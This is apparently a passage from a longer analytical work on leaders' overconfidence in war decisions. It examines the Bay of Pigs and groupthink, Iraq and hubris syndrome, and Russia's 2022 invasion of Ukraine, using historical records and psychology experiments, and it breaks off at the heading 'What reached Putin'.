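The chiefs ended their February evaluation by giving the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant this as a warning. *War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) compares the phrase to a grade of C for "fair" work. About fifteen years later, Gray told the historian Peter Wyden that the chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled reading the phrase as Gray intended. General David Shoup, who was head of the Marine Corps and one of the chiefs, recalled thinking that the plan should have worked. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan.

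His reading was natural. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a workshop whose participants had to turn "a fair chance" into a number. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice Gray's figure.

Gray knew how the invasion had ended, so he may have remembered the chiefs as more pessimistic than they were. But their evaluation contains plenty of warnings. It relied on second- and third-hand reports of the exiles' fighting ability. The exiles had received no training in landing from the sea, and only 18 of the 826 had been assigned to supply. The air strikes could fail if Cuba had jets. The chiefs were also judging the Trinidad plan, which they preferred to the Bay of Pigs, so their odds for the invasion that took place should have been below three in ten.

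A numerical probability would have made the chiefs' meaning clear, though it might not have changed the decision. McNamara said he had known that the chiefs thought success unlikely, but he still favoured going ahead because he did not expect a better opportunity to remove Castro. Numerical estimates can also confuse the people who ask for them. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan at anything from 30% to 95%, and Obama complained that the debate had left him more confused. He could at least see that his advisers disagreed, whereas Kennedy thought he had a consensus.

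### Objections on paper

On 31 March, Bowles (1961) told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing". Janis recounts that Rusk did not pass the objection on to the group.

On 4 April Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to a meeting of the planners. Fulbright spoke against the invasion. Notes that Gray wrote up in May record that Rusk opposed it too, while McNamara and two officials responsible for Latin America approved. At another meeting two days later, Kennedy asked Rusk again. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting, which draws on the same notes, Rusk now said the plan was as good as anyone could devise, though he did not say it would work, and turned to what might follow.

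Schlesinger said little in the meetings, for which he later reproached himself, but he put his objections in writing. In his memo of 5 April he told Kennedy that one landing would probably not topple Castro and that the evidence for an uprising was inconclusive. He expected the fighting to drag on and the pressure on Washington to send in the Marines to grow. Even so, he thought the risks of invading only "slightly" outweighed the risks of calling off the invasion. Five days later he sent another memo, mostly about how to limit the political damage, in which he suggested that junior officials tell any lies the operation required.

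Kennedy still had doubts, but a telegram on 13 April from Jack Hawkins, a Marine colonel, largely removed them. Hawkins wrote that he shared the exile leaders' confidence that they would win the first battles and overthrow Castro. He knew the force well, but he had helped prepare it for battle, so he was in effect judging his own work.

### Three days in April

On 15 April exile pilots bombed Cuban airfields but destroyed only part of Castro's air force. A second raid was planned for the morning of the landing, but Kennedy postponed it after Rusk advised against it for political reasons. Bissell and the CIA's deputy director protested to Rusk, who offered to let them speak to the president, but they saw no point in it.

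The exiles landed on 17 April. That day Cuban aircraft sank two of their ships, which carried much of their ammunition. The jets the chiefs had worried about were trainers, but they could beat the exiles' old bombers. By 19 April the men on the beach had run out of ammunition. More than 100 of them died and the Cubans captured nearly 1,200.

Supporters of the plan blamed its failure on the cancelled air raid. The raid might well have saved the ships, but the Joint Chiefs had already concluded that a beachhead could not last without an uprising or reinforcements.

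### Janis's theory

Janis defined groupthink as what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Close ties are the main precondition. Groupthink becomes more likely when the group is cut off from outside opinion, when its leader makes his preference clear, when it has no regular method for examining proposals, and when its members come from similar backgrounds. Stress also contributes, especially if nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's.

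He listed eight symptoms:

1. Members feel invulnerable, which makes them too optimistic and too willing to take risks.
2. They explain away warnings together.
3. They take their own side's morality for granted.
4. They see the enemy as too weak or stupid to resist effectively, or too evil to negotiate with.
5. They put pressure on anyone who argues against the group.
6. They keep their own doubts to themselves, as Schlesinger did in meetings.
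7. They take silence for consent and so believe that everyone agrees.
8. Some of them act as "mindguards", who shield the leader and the group from unwelcome views. Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to press his objections, because the president had made up his mind.

The first and fourth symptoms closely resemble positive illusions. The last four describe how a group can fail to correct such errors, whoever made them first. That part of the theory would matter even if the group's members were no more overconfident than anyone else.

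Janis's remedies are mostly meant to bring out doubts. The leader should ask every member to criticise proposals, and he should accept criticism of his own ideas and keep his preference to himself at the start. Separate teams should work on the same question. Members should consult trusted colleagues outside the group and invite outside experts to challenge the group's views. At each meeting someone should play devil's advocate. The group should spend time working out what a rival's warning signals might mean. After reaching a provisional decision, it should meet again so that members can raise any remaining doubts.

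### The missile crisis of 1962

Janis found a model of good practice in the same administration. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a committee that included Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and others who had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. This time he asked them to question everything, whatever their department. They split into smaller groups, which wrote rival plans for an air strike and a naval blockade and then criticised each other's work. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. Many in the group had favoured an air strike at first, but Kennedy chose the blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

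Because the men were largely the same, Janis could argue that the procedure had made the difference. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the discussions, and the tapes support part of this account. His advisers compared several courses of action, disagreed openly and changed their minds. We know less about the meetings he missed, which he did not record.

Other parts of the record fit Janis's advice poorly. Kennedy did not hide his preferences. On the first day he said the United States would at least have to destroy the missiles in Cuba. On 27 October he argued, against most of the committee, for considering a trade that would give up American missiles in Turkey. That evening he and a handful of advisers settled on a secret promise to remove them, which he kept from the rest of the committee. So the group probably helped to stop an early air strike, but Kennedy made one of the most important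 concessions outside it.

The two decisions also differed in ways unrelated to procedure. In 1961 Kennedy inherited a plan from an agency that had spent a year on it and wanted it carried out. In 1962 he started with photographs and no favoured plan, and he had learned to distrust confident experts. Despite its careful discussion, the committee did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

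Beckner, in *Decision-Making during Crisis*, looked for signs of groupthink in the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Kennedy's decisions on Vietnam, and found that the cases with more signs tended to have poorer decision processes. But this comes close to measuring the same thing twice, because suppressing doubts is both a sign of groupthink and a poor process. Three famous cases with known endings also cannot show that groupthink caused the failures.

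### Politics and misleading advice

In 1998 the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified papers, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not seen. He concluded that much of the new evidence did not support Janis's account. He gave more weight to Kennedy's political calculations and to the misleading advice Kennedy received.

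Much in the documents supports Kramer. Kennedy feared the embarrassment of disbanding the exile force and being told that he had thrown away the last good opportunity to save Cuba from communism. Schlesinger, too, thought that cancelling might look like a failure of nerve. Political worries, unlike a wish for harmony among his advisers, also explain why Kennedy kept making the operation less visible even though this hurt its military prospects.

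Kennedy also received bad advice. In November 1960, CIA staff had judged a larger landing unachievable without the Defense Department, yet the agency told Kennedy that a smaller one was sound. The Taylor inquiry found that the people running the operation had not always made the consequences of decisions clear to senior officials, and that the chiefs had seemed to approve the Bay of Pigs plan despite their reservations. The CIA's *Inspector General's Survey of Cuban Operation*, which drew on interviews with about 125 agency employees, was harsher. In his rebuttal, *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell*, Bissell lists among the survey's most serious charges a failure "to appraise the chances of success realistically". All these investigators knew that the invasion had failed, and each institution had reason to blame another. The CIA staff's pessimistic notes from November 1960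 are better evidence because they were written before the invasion.

*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes a different group process, a "runaway norm" that escalates until the group goes too far. This may describe the mood among the planners, but it does not fit what happened to the plan. Kennedy's revisions made the plan more cautious, and he cancelled an air strike the day before the landing.

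Kramer's explanation is also incomplete, because political fears can explain why Kennedy wanted the invasion to succeed but not why he thought it would. He could have learned the chiefs' odds by asking one more question, and at least one of them, Shoup, would apparently have given a different answer from Gray's. But Kramer's account does not depend on the advisers having been close friends. Most of them had worked together for only a few months, so intense loyalty to the group is a doubtful cause of their silence. Deference to a popular new president is a simpler explanation. Advisers may also agree because it serves their careers, a motive that matters more in the case of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

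### Groups in experiments

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* notes that textbook writers and journalists adopted the theory quickly and that little research tested it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical case studies and laboratory experiments, and valued the theory mainly for the research it had stimulated.

The full theory is hard to test, because an experimenter would have to create a close-knit group, isolate it, put it under stress and give it a domineering leader. Most researchers have tested only one or two of these conditions at a time. In an experiment published in 1977, Matie Flowers trained some group leaders to announce their own solution at the start and others to invite everyone's views first. Groups with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts she had given them. Whether the members already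 knew one another made no significant difference. Later experiments found inconsistent effects of close ties, which Janis considered the most important condition, but they gave better support for the effect of a leader who pushes his own view.

Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022) asked whether groups are less prone than individuals to the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon described. They ran three large experiments on three of those biases: thinking less of an offer because an enemy made it, reading hostile intent into an opponent's actions, and gambling to avoid a certain loss. Participants decided alone, in a group of equals, or in a group with a leader.

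The groups were just as biased as the individuals. Neither way of organising a group reduced the biases significantly. Groups with more varied members did about as well as uniform ones, though they were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. If everyone in a group tends to make the same mistake, they are unlikely to notice it through discussion.

This result counts against the hope that advisers will automatically correct a leader's errors, but it also doesn't support the idea that groups generally make such errors worse. However, the researchers did not test overconfidence about one's own strength, and the members of an experimental group have no president to please.

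Janis's theory holds up best on leaders and procedure. When a leader's preference is clear and nobody has the job of asking for objections, people who know something important may keep it to themselves or tone it down. At the Bay of Pigs this applied to Rusk, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs, whether or not they felt any special loyalty to one another. Janis's remedies can bring out knowledge that somebody already has, provided the people or machines a leader consults don't simply flatter him. Asking each of the chiefs for a written estimate, for example, might have ended Kennedy's belief that they all supported the plan. Such remedies will help much less when everyone shares a mistaken belief.

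## Iraq in 2003 and hubris syndrome

American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 to disarm and overthrow Saddam Hussein. They took Baghdad within three weeks, but the violence that followed lasted for years. The conflict had killed 179 British and almost 4,500 American personnel and more than 100,000 Iraqis by the time British combat troops left in 2009, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016).

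David Owen, a neurologist who later became British foreign secretary, believes that power had changed the personalities of President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair by the time they chose this war. He calls the change hubris syndrome. He blames the leader himself, whereas someone who explained the war by groupthink would put much of the blame on how advisers behave around a leader. To judge Owen's idea, we first need to know what Bush and Blair got wrong.

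### A correct forecast and a failed one

Washington judged the battle well. Saddam's government fell well within the five months that Rumsfeld had allowed, and about 140 Americans died before Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May, roughly as many as in the Gulf War of 1991. In February 2002 Kenneth Adelman, a former arms-control official, had predicted that liberating Iraq would be a "cakewalk". He was writing about the defeat of Saddam's forces, and he was right about that, although in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Kahneman and Renshon call such claims "just the latest in a long string of bad hawkish predictions".

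The forecast of what would follow the invasion was much less accurate. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called such figures far too high, saying he found it hard to conceive that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. But keeping order can take more troops because they are needed everywhere at once, whereas an army can defeat another by breaking it in a few places.

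The plans matched Wolfowitz's expectations. In August 2002 American military planners assumed that only about 5,000 US troops would still be in Iraq at the end of 2006. There were more than 130,000. In April 2003 the head of the American aid agency estimated the US share of reconstruction costs at $1.7 billion, but by November Congress had approved about $18 billion. Such plans are better evidence than speeches of what officials expected, though a small, cheap occupation was also easier to sell to the public.

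In *Waging War, Planning Peace* (2015), the political scientist Aaron Rapport offers an explanation that does not depend on a change of personality. People tend to think about distant events in terms of what they want to achieve, and about near events in terms of how to achieve it. For officials preparing an invasion, the battle is near and the occupation is distant, so they study the practical difficulties of the battle and see the occupation mainly as the goal. This would explain how the same people could judge the battle so well and the occupation so badly, which a general tendency to overrate one's own side does not explain.

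The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), blames fear and power as well as hubris. In his account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 left Bush afraid that Saddam might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, and American strength made it seem possible to remove the danger. Leffler also faults Bush for failing to settle his officials' quarrels about what to do after victory. If he is right, overconfidence made the war look easier than it was but was not the motive for it.

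### What Blair was told

The British record is easier to judge because an official inquiry, led by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, spent seven years on it. Britain had little recent experience to draw on. Chilcot (2016) pointed out in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* that the country had not taken part in the invasion and full-scale occupation of a sovereign state since the Second World War.

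Blair told the inquiry that nobody could have foreseen the difficulties that followed the invasion. Chilcot replied, "We do not agree that hindsight is required" (The Irish Times, *Chilcot report into Iraq war reveals litany of bloody failures*). Officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity.

From September 2002, the Foreign Office and the intelligence agencies warned that a war would create an "easier environment for terrorists", according to The Independent's *Chilcot report*. In December the Foreign Office gave the Americans a paper on Islamism in Iraq, in which it anticipated the rise of extremist groups after the war. That month the Ministry of Defence regarded planning for Iraq after Saddam as "strategically decisive", according to Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report*.

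British plans did not reflect these warnings. The Institute for Government quotes the inquiry's finding that the plans assumed Britain could quickly withdraw many of its troops and would need to send very few civilians. The military had little time to prepare even for the invasion. In January 2003 it had to move its part of the planned attack from northern to southern Iraq because Turkey would not let it use Turkish territory.

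Hindsight can still affect which warnings investigators notice. American planners also prepared for large numbers of refugees and burning oil wells, and these dangers mostly did not materialize. A government that receives dozens of warnings cannot treat them all as likely, so Blair was not necessarily wrong to discount civil strife just because somebody had predicted it.

The inquiry's criticism of what Blair failed to ask is harder to answer. It found that he "did not press President Bush for definite assurances about US plans" (quoted in New Statesman, 2016). It also found that he never sought advice on whether the lack of a satisfactory plan should change the terms on which Britain took part, and that he did not make agreement on a plan a condition of joining. This would have been careless even if the occupation had gone well. It looks more like too much trust in an ally than an inflated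 view of British strength. British observers had made a similar mistake in 1914, when they expected too much of Russia.

Others in Blair's government were also at fault. Hardman's *How the UK messed up Iraq* quotes the inquiry's finding that government departments and their ministers "failed to put collective weight behind the task". A theory about Blair's personality cannot explain why they did too little.

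The belief that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons was a different kind of mistake, because officials overrated their enemy's weapons rather than their own. They were too certain of what Iraq possessed, which is overprecision. Chilcot said that policy had rested on flawed intelligence that nobody had challenged (Fortune, 2016).

### Fourteen signs

Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed hubris syndrome in the medical journal *Brain* in 2009. Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, lists the fourteen signs they look for. The five in italics are those they found in no recognised disorder. The leader:

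1. sees the world mainly as a place to exercise power and seek glory;
2. tends to do things that will make him look good;
3. cares too much about image and presentation;
4. talks about his work in a messianic way;
5. *identifies himself so closely with his country or organisation that he thinks its interests and his own are the same;*
6. *speaks of himself in the third person or as "we";*
7. has excessive confidence in his own judgement and contempt for advice or criticism;
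8. has an exaggerated belief in what he can personally achieve;
9. feels that he answers to history or God, and not to colleagues or the public;
10. *is certain that history or God will vindicate him;*
11. loses contact with reality, often as he becomes more isolated;
12. *is restless, reckless and impulsive;*
13. *lets the moral rightness of a policy excuse him from considering its practicality, cost or results;*
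14. makes a mess of policy because he is too self-confident to worry about the details.

Of the other nine signs, seven correspond to criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, one to antisocial and one to histrionic. To qualify, a leader must show at least three of the fourteen signs, including at least one of the five in italics. The signs must also appear after the leader has held substantial power for some time. This requirement separates the syndrome from personality disorders, which usually begin by early adulthood. Owen expects the signs to fade when the leader loses power.

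Owen and Davidson considered American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. They judged that Bush had developed the syndrome, as had four prime ministers: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Blair. They relied mainly on biographies and other published accounts and examined none of these leaders as patients, though Owen had met Blair several times. Owen left out leaders with a known psychiatric illness, especially depression, because the manic phases of bipolar disorder are hard to recognise from biographies.

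In Owen's account, the attacks of 11 September set off Bush's hubris and Vice President Dick Cheney made it worse. Blair's began with the Kosovo war of 1999, when one of President Clinton's staff said Blair had "sprinkled too much adrenaline on his cornflakes". The planning for Iraq fits the last two signs closely. Both leaders were convinced that removing Saddam was right, and neither made sure there was a workable plan for governing the country afterwards.

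Owen thinks a frank adviser can hold the syndrome back. Franklin Roosevelt's was Louis Howe, who had rooms in the White House and would call the president a "damned fool" to his face. Howe died in 1936. The next year Roosevelt tried to add six justices to the Supreme Court, and the Senate rejected his bill by 70 votes to 20. Owen finds "many hubristic traits" in Roosevelt but does not believe he had the syndrome. Since three signs can be enough for a diagnosis, Owen's verdicts seem to depend on his general impression of each leader as well as on the list of signs.

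### Problems with the diagnosis

The fourteenth sign fits Iraq best, but it is also the most open to objection because nobody can observe it until a policy has gone wrong. If Iraq had quickly become a stable democracy, Bush's lack of interest in detail might have passed for good delegation. We also can't use hubris syndrome to explain the neglected planning if that neglect is how we diagnosed it. The seventh sign, excessive confidence, makes the argument circular in another way, because leaders diagnosed partly by that sign will naturally turn out to be overconfident.

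In *Mental states and political decisions*, Freedman (2011), a historian of war who was then a member of Chilcot's inquiry, asks how anyone can judge when self-confidence becomes "excessive" or when boldness becomes recklessness. His example is Thatcher's decision in 1982 to fight Argentina for the Falkland Islands, which he calls an enormous gamble. Britain won, but he thinks people would still be arguing about how reckless she was if it had lost. He adds that egomaniacs are sometimes right when sensible opinion is wrong.

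Owen's threshold is also low. A leader needs only three of the fourteen signs, including at least one of the five unique to the syndrome. If observers saw each sign in one leader in five, and the signs were unrelated, about 47% of leaders would qualify by chance. The share would be lower if the signs tended to occur in the same people, as Owen believes, but no one has shown that they do. Testing this would require independent judges to rate many leaders, preferably from evidence that did not reveal how their policies turned out.

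Owen was not an independent judge. He had led a party that opposed Thatcher, and he had written about Bush, Blair and hubris before the 2009 article appeared. His *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* describes several more books and a trust he helped found in 2011 to promote research on how power changes leaders. This does not make him wrong, and he has been fairly modest about the idea. The title of the *Brain* article ended with a question mark, and he accepts that doctors may come to regard hubris as merely an occupational hazard of leadership.

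Owen's two main cases don't fit the syndrome's expected course very well. Bush had been president for only 26 months when he invaded Iraq. Owen can point to 11 September as a trigger, but the shock of the attacks alone might explain the change in Bush, without any effect of power. Blair had been in office for almost six years, but Owen writes that Blair seemed just as carried away three years after leaving office, although the syndrome is supposed to fade.

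In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze set out five kinds of evidence that psychiatrists can use to judge a proposed diagnosis. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, applied them to hubris syndrome. He is a psychiatrist who wants his profession to take the idea seriously, but he found large gaps in the evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What exists for hubris syndrome |
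|---|---|
| Clinical description | A very good one, though some signs combine several symptoms |
| Laboratory study | Differences in the way some leaders speak |
| Exclusion of other disorders | Difficult, especially for narcissistic personality disorder, because leaders will not cooperate |
| Follow-up over time | No systematic study that Selten knows of |
| Family study | Not very useful, since great power seldom comes to more than one member of a family |

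The laboratory evidence comes from word counts. Researchers compared how often leaders said "we", "us" and "our" with how often they said "I", "me" and "my", and found that those thought to have the syndrome used the plural relatively more. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* describes an attempt to identify affected Hungarian prime ministers from markers in their spontaneous speech. But the royal "we" is one of the fourteen signs of the syndrome, so finding it in leaders who have the diagnosis is little further evidence. Prime ministers may also say "we" because they speak for a cabinet.

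Selten would replace the fourteen signs with a simpler test. To meet it, a person must become markedly more grandiose after gaining power or achieving great success, and also more irresponsible, impulsive or reckless, or worse at planning. He suggests following successful young politicians and business people who agree to take part, as well as heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years. Following people from before they gain power would test Owen's central claim, that power changes them. Until someone does this, hubris syndrome is a description of how some leaders behave, and we have little reason to think we have found the cause.

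### Does feeling powerful make people overconfident?

Even if power does not give leaders a medical condition, it might still make them more confident, and psychologists can test this in experiments. *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012) describes some of the five experiments that Nathanael Fast and three colleagues ran. In one, participants wrote about a time when they had power over other people or a time when they lacked it, then answered six factual questions and bet money on how accurate their answers were. Those who had written about having power lost money, while the others bet more cautiously and did not.

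In another experiment, Fast and colleagues assigned participants powerful or less powerful roles, then gave them a fake leadership aptitude test with random scores. Power again led people to lose money on their bets, unless they had received a low score and so had reason to doubt their competence. This suggests that power causes overprecision by making people feel capable, and that an adviser who reminds a leader of past mistakes might help.

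Fast also worked on an earlier experiment on the illusion of control (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2008). Participants predicted the result of a die roll, then chose whether to roll the die themselves or let someone else roll it. All of those led to feel powerful chose to roll, compared with 58% of those led to feel powerless. Choosing to roll did no harm, though, so this is weaker evidence of bad judgement than the lost bets.

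Rapport's explanation of the Iraq planning suggests another possible effect of power. Some psychologists think that power encourages abstract thinking, and people who think abstractly may not notice how little they know about the details. Most people believe they understand how a sewing machine works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Other researchers have found the same illusion about government policies. In three studies with 607 participants, reported in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) tested whether power makes the illusion worse. In one study, they tried to make some participants feel powerful by asking them to imagine choosing a flatmate from a list of applicants, while others imagined urgently needing a room.

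Power made participants more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion. Almost anyone, powerful or not, may therefore think they understand how to run an occupied country until they have to describe how it would work. Blair could have asked Bush's officials to describe how the occupation would work, including who would police Baghdad in the first week and who would pay the police.

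These experiments support the milder claim that feeling powerful can make people surer of themselves, at least briefly. They don't show how large the effect is in someone who has held real power for years. Writing about a memory or imagining a spare room is very different from commanding an army, and a head of government may get used to power. Friedman found that security officials were about as overconfident as members of the public, which gives some reason to doubt that the lasting effect is large, though none of those officials ran a country.

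Leaders may also be affected by how powerful they think their country is. The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy reports in *Hawks Become Us* that people in the United States, China and Russia who saw their country as more powerful also held more hawkish views. In a separate experiment in May 2024, he asked 1,434 American adults to imagine leading a country whose neighbour might be developing nuclear weapons. Everyone read that if the neighbour got the weapons, there was a 10% chance it would eventually attack with them. A strike had a 90% chance of stopping the weapons programme for participants whose country was much stronger than the neighbour, and a 5% chance for those whose country was much weaker.

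Leaders of the stronger country were more willing to attack, by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is reasonable because their attack was far more likely to work. They also thought the neighbour had more aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, although the stated risk was the same for everyone. They were 0.45 points more confident, out of ten, that they had judged the threat correctly. These last two effects are small, and the confidence may have been justified, because the neighbour was imaginary and had no real intentions to check the answers against. In Pomeroy's earlier experiment with 880 adults in Beijing, power also made a neighbour seem slightly more threatening.

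He has found similar patterns among people who work on foreign policy. A column in the Oman Observer describes his study of American diplomatic cables from the Cold War, in which officials who expressed a stronger sense of American power saw greater threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The column suggests that this may help explain the attack on Iraq. It would fit Leffler's picture of a president who was both frightened and confident of his country's strength. However, officials who fear an enemy may also emphasise their own side's strength to argue for action, so the cables can't show whether the sense of power or the fear came first. In 2003 the United States also had a reason for fear unrelated to its sense of power, because terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people there eighteen months earlier.

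## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south. Its main force headed for Kyiv, the capital, which Russia hoped to seize quickly. About five weeks later that force retreated with heavy losses, and Russia turned to Donbas, the eastern region where it had been fighting Ukraine since 2014.

Outsiders can't read President Vladimir Putin's private papers, but Ukrainian troops captured copies of the orders that many Russian units carried. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) used these orders and data from Ukraine's General Staff to reconstruct the Russian plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, and he and one co-author took part in Ukraine's wartime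 decisions. The study calls itself testimony rather than scholarship because much of its evidence is secret. Ukrainian officers may be inclined to see arrogance in their enemy, but the study is also frank about Ukraine's mistakes and concludes that the Russian plan came closer to success than most people realise.

### What Russia expected

The Kremlin planned to defeat Ukraine in ten days, then occupy the country and be ready to annex it by August. The plan relied on four assumptions: that speed would make any foreign response irrelevant, that pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up once their leaders were gone, that control of heating, electricity and money would keep everyone else quiet, and that the Russian army could beat the Ukrainian one. Even if each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only about 41%.

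The study allows a comparison of the main expectations with what happened.

| Expectation | Evidence for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only scattered resistance would remain after ten days | The timetable of a Russian tank army, captured near Kyiv | The advance stalled within three days |
| Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops | Russian planning documents | Ukraine had far more trained reservists than Russia assumed |
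| Ukraine's leaders would flee, or Russian agents would kill or capture them | The tasks given to Russia's special services | Ukraine's security service found and destroyed the groups sent into Kyiv |
| Ukrainian commanders might surrender | Personal messages to generals and colonels | The appeals failed |
| The first strikes would cripple Ukraine's air defences | Russian aircraft flew without jamming equipment | Russia hit about 75% of fixed sites but only 10% of mobile ones |
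| Other countries would respond too late | The emphasis on speed | Western supplies sustained Ukraine from April |
| Russia would control Ukraine by summer | Orders to troops in autumn 2021 to expect nine months away | Russia gave up on Kyiv and fought on in the east |

The Kremlin expected most Ukrainians to be passive, but it did not expect all of them to welcome its soldiers. It sent riot police and the national guard to deal with protests, and its security services drew up lists of people to kill, intimidate or recruit. The nine-month orders also suggest that it foresaw a short campaign followed by a long occupation.

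Secrecy could by itself explain much of the Russian troops' shortage of ammunition, fuel, food and maps. The Kremlin wanted surprise, so most units received their orders only about 24 hours before the invasion and had little time to collect supplies. The shortages are therefore not clear evidence that Russian leaders expected little fighting.

The way the troops advanced is better evidence that Russia expected a short war. Their orders were to drive along the roads in columns, as if moving between bases, and to go around any resistance. Many soldiers arrived in Ukrainian towns with their weapons unloaded. Russia also spared the railways and power stations at first because it wanted to use them during the occupation, which made sense only if the war would be short. In March Ukraine was still using the railways to run three or four military trains a day.

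### A plan with no alternative

Russia's plan may have been workable despite the defeat at Kyiv. Russia achieved surprise, and on the main route to the capital it had twelve times as many troops as Ukraine. In the south it took the cities of Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have succeeded if the Russians had carried it out competently.

The lack of any alternative plan is harder to defend. The plan included no points at which commanders would check progress and reconsider, and no instructions for what to do if the rapid advance failed. Even planners who gave it an 80% chance of success would have had good reason to prepare for failure. The Russian planners acted as though success was certain, which is overprecision whatever the true odds were.

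When the plan failed, Russian commanders near Kyiv didn't know where many of their own units were. They kept sending new troops along the same roads, and into manoeuvres that Ukraine had already detected. By the time their general understood the situation, he had to either cut the roads west of the city or withdraw. He tried to cut the roads first, and lost many more men.

Russian forces did better at Mariupol, a southern port where they expected fierce resistance. They surrounded the city as planned and adapted quickly after early losses, combining tanks and infantry in assault groups. Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe that similar preparation could have made a difference elsewhere. But Mariupol was also easier to isolate than Kyiv, so we can't attribute the whole difference to what the Russians expected.

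### Foreign analysts expected it too

Many people with no reason to flatter the Russian army also expected it to win quickly. *The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026) reprints a *Guardian* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders. The investigation found that the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, correctly predicted the invasion but treated a swift Russian takeover as certain.

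This weakens the explanation that Russia's leaders flattered themselves. If well-informed foreigners had put Russia's chance of quickly taking Kyiv at 80% and the Kremlin had put it at 95%, Russian vanity could explain the 15-point difference, but it could hardly explain why the foreigners' estimate was so high. Nobody has published such figures for Putin and his advisers, so we don't know whether their estimate differed from that of well-informed foreigners.

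However, the foreign forecasts are an imperfect benchmark. Western agencies knew Russia's war plans in detail and may have absorbed some of the planners' confidence. They may also have exaggerated Russian strength because Russia was an adversary. The same forecast was less excusable in Moscow than in Washington, because the Kremlin should have known more than any foreigner about how well its soldiers were trained and whether anyone had told them they were going to war.

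Ukraine's analysts made a different mistake. They concluded that Russia had too few troops north of Kyiv to surround and capture the city, so they took the build-up there for a diversion and expected the main attack in Donbas. They also intercepted communications in which Russian soldiers clearly didn't believe they were going to war. The Ukrainians were right about what the force could achieve, but they seem to have assumed that the Kremlin knew it too, and they left the road to Kyiv almost undefended. An overconfident attacker can gain surprise because a sensible defender doesn't expect an attack that is likely to fail.

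### Johnson on fear and overconfidence

In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), Dominic Johnson considers the invasion a clear case of overconfidence. He argues that Russia overrated its capabilities and its control over events, and underrated Ukraine's resistance, foreign sanctions and the help Ukraine would receive. He compares the invasion with Russia's war against Japan in 1904–05, when Russia underestimated an enemy with a better navy and three times as many soldiers.

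Johnson also tries to explain why a government that feels threatened would start a war. People give more weight to bad news than to equally good news, which he calls a negativity bias. He argues that this bias makes states exaggerate the dangers around them, while positive illusions make them overestimate their ability to deal with those dangers. In his account, Russia therefore exaggerated the threat to its security and thought it could remove that threat by force.

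The combination is plausible, and the negativity bias might also explain why Western agencies overrated Russia. But Johnson says that the negative bias applies to other countries and the positive one to ourselves, and Russia's worst errors don't fit this division. It seems to have exaggerated the threat from Ukraine and its allies while underestimating Ukraine's ability to fight. Johnson could reply that fear distorts judgments of an enemy's intentions more than judgments of its strength. But without a rule like this, his two biases could explain almost any overestimate or underestimate of an enemy. Johnson also notes that many outside observers expected a quick Russian victory, but he does not discuss how this affects his argument.

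At least one of Russia's expectations, about how foreign governments would respond, had a reasonable basis. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, Western governments saw that the supporting units needed for an invasion were missing and correctly dismissed the threat, since this was only an exercise. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, the Kremlin learned that it could bring up those units faster than the West could send help. Its expectations of foreign governments in 2022 were too optimistic, but it had based them on how those governments had behaved and not simply on a high opinion of itself.

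### What reached Putin

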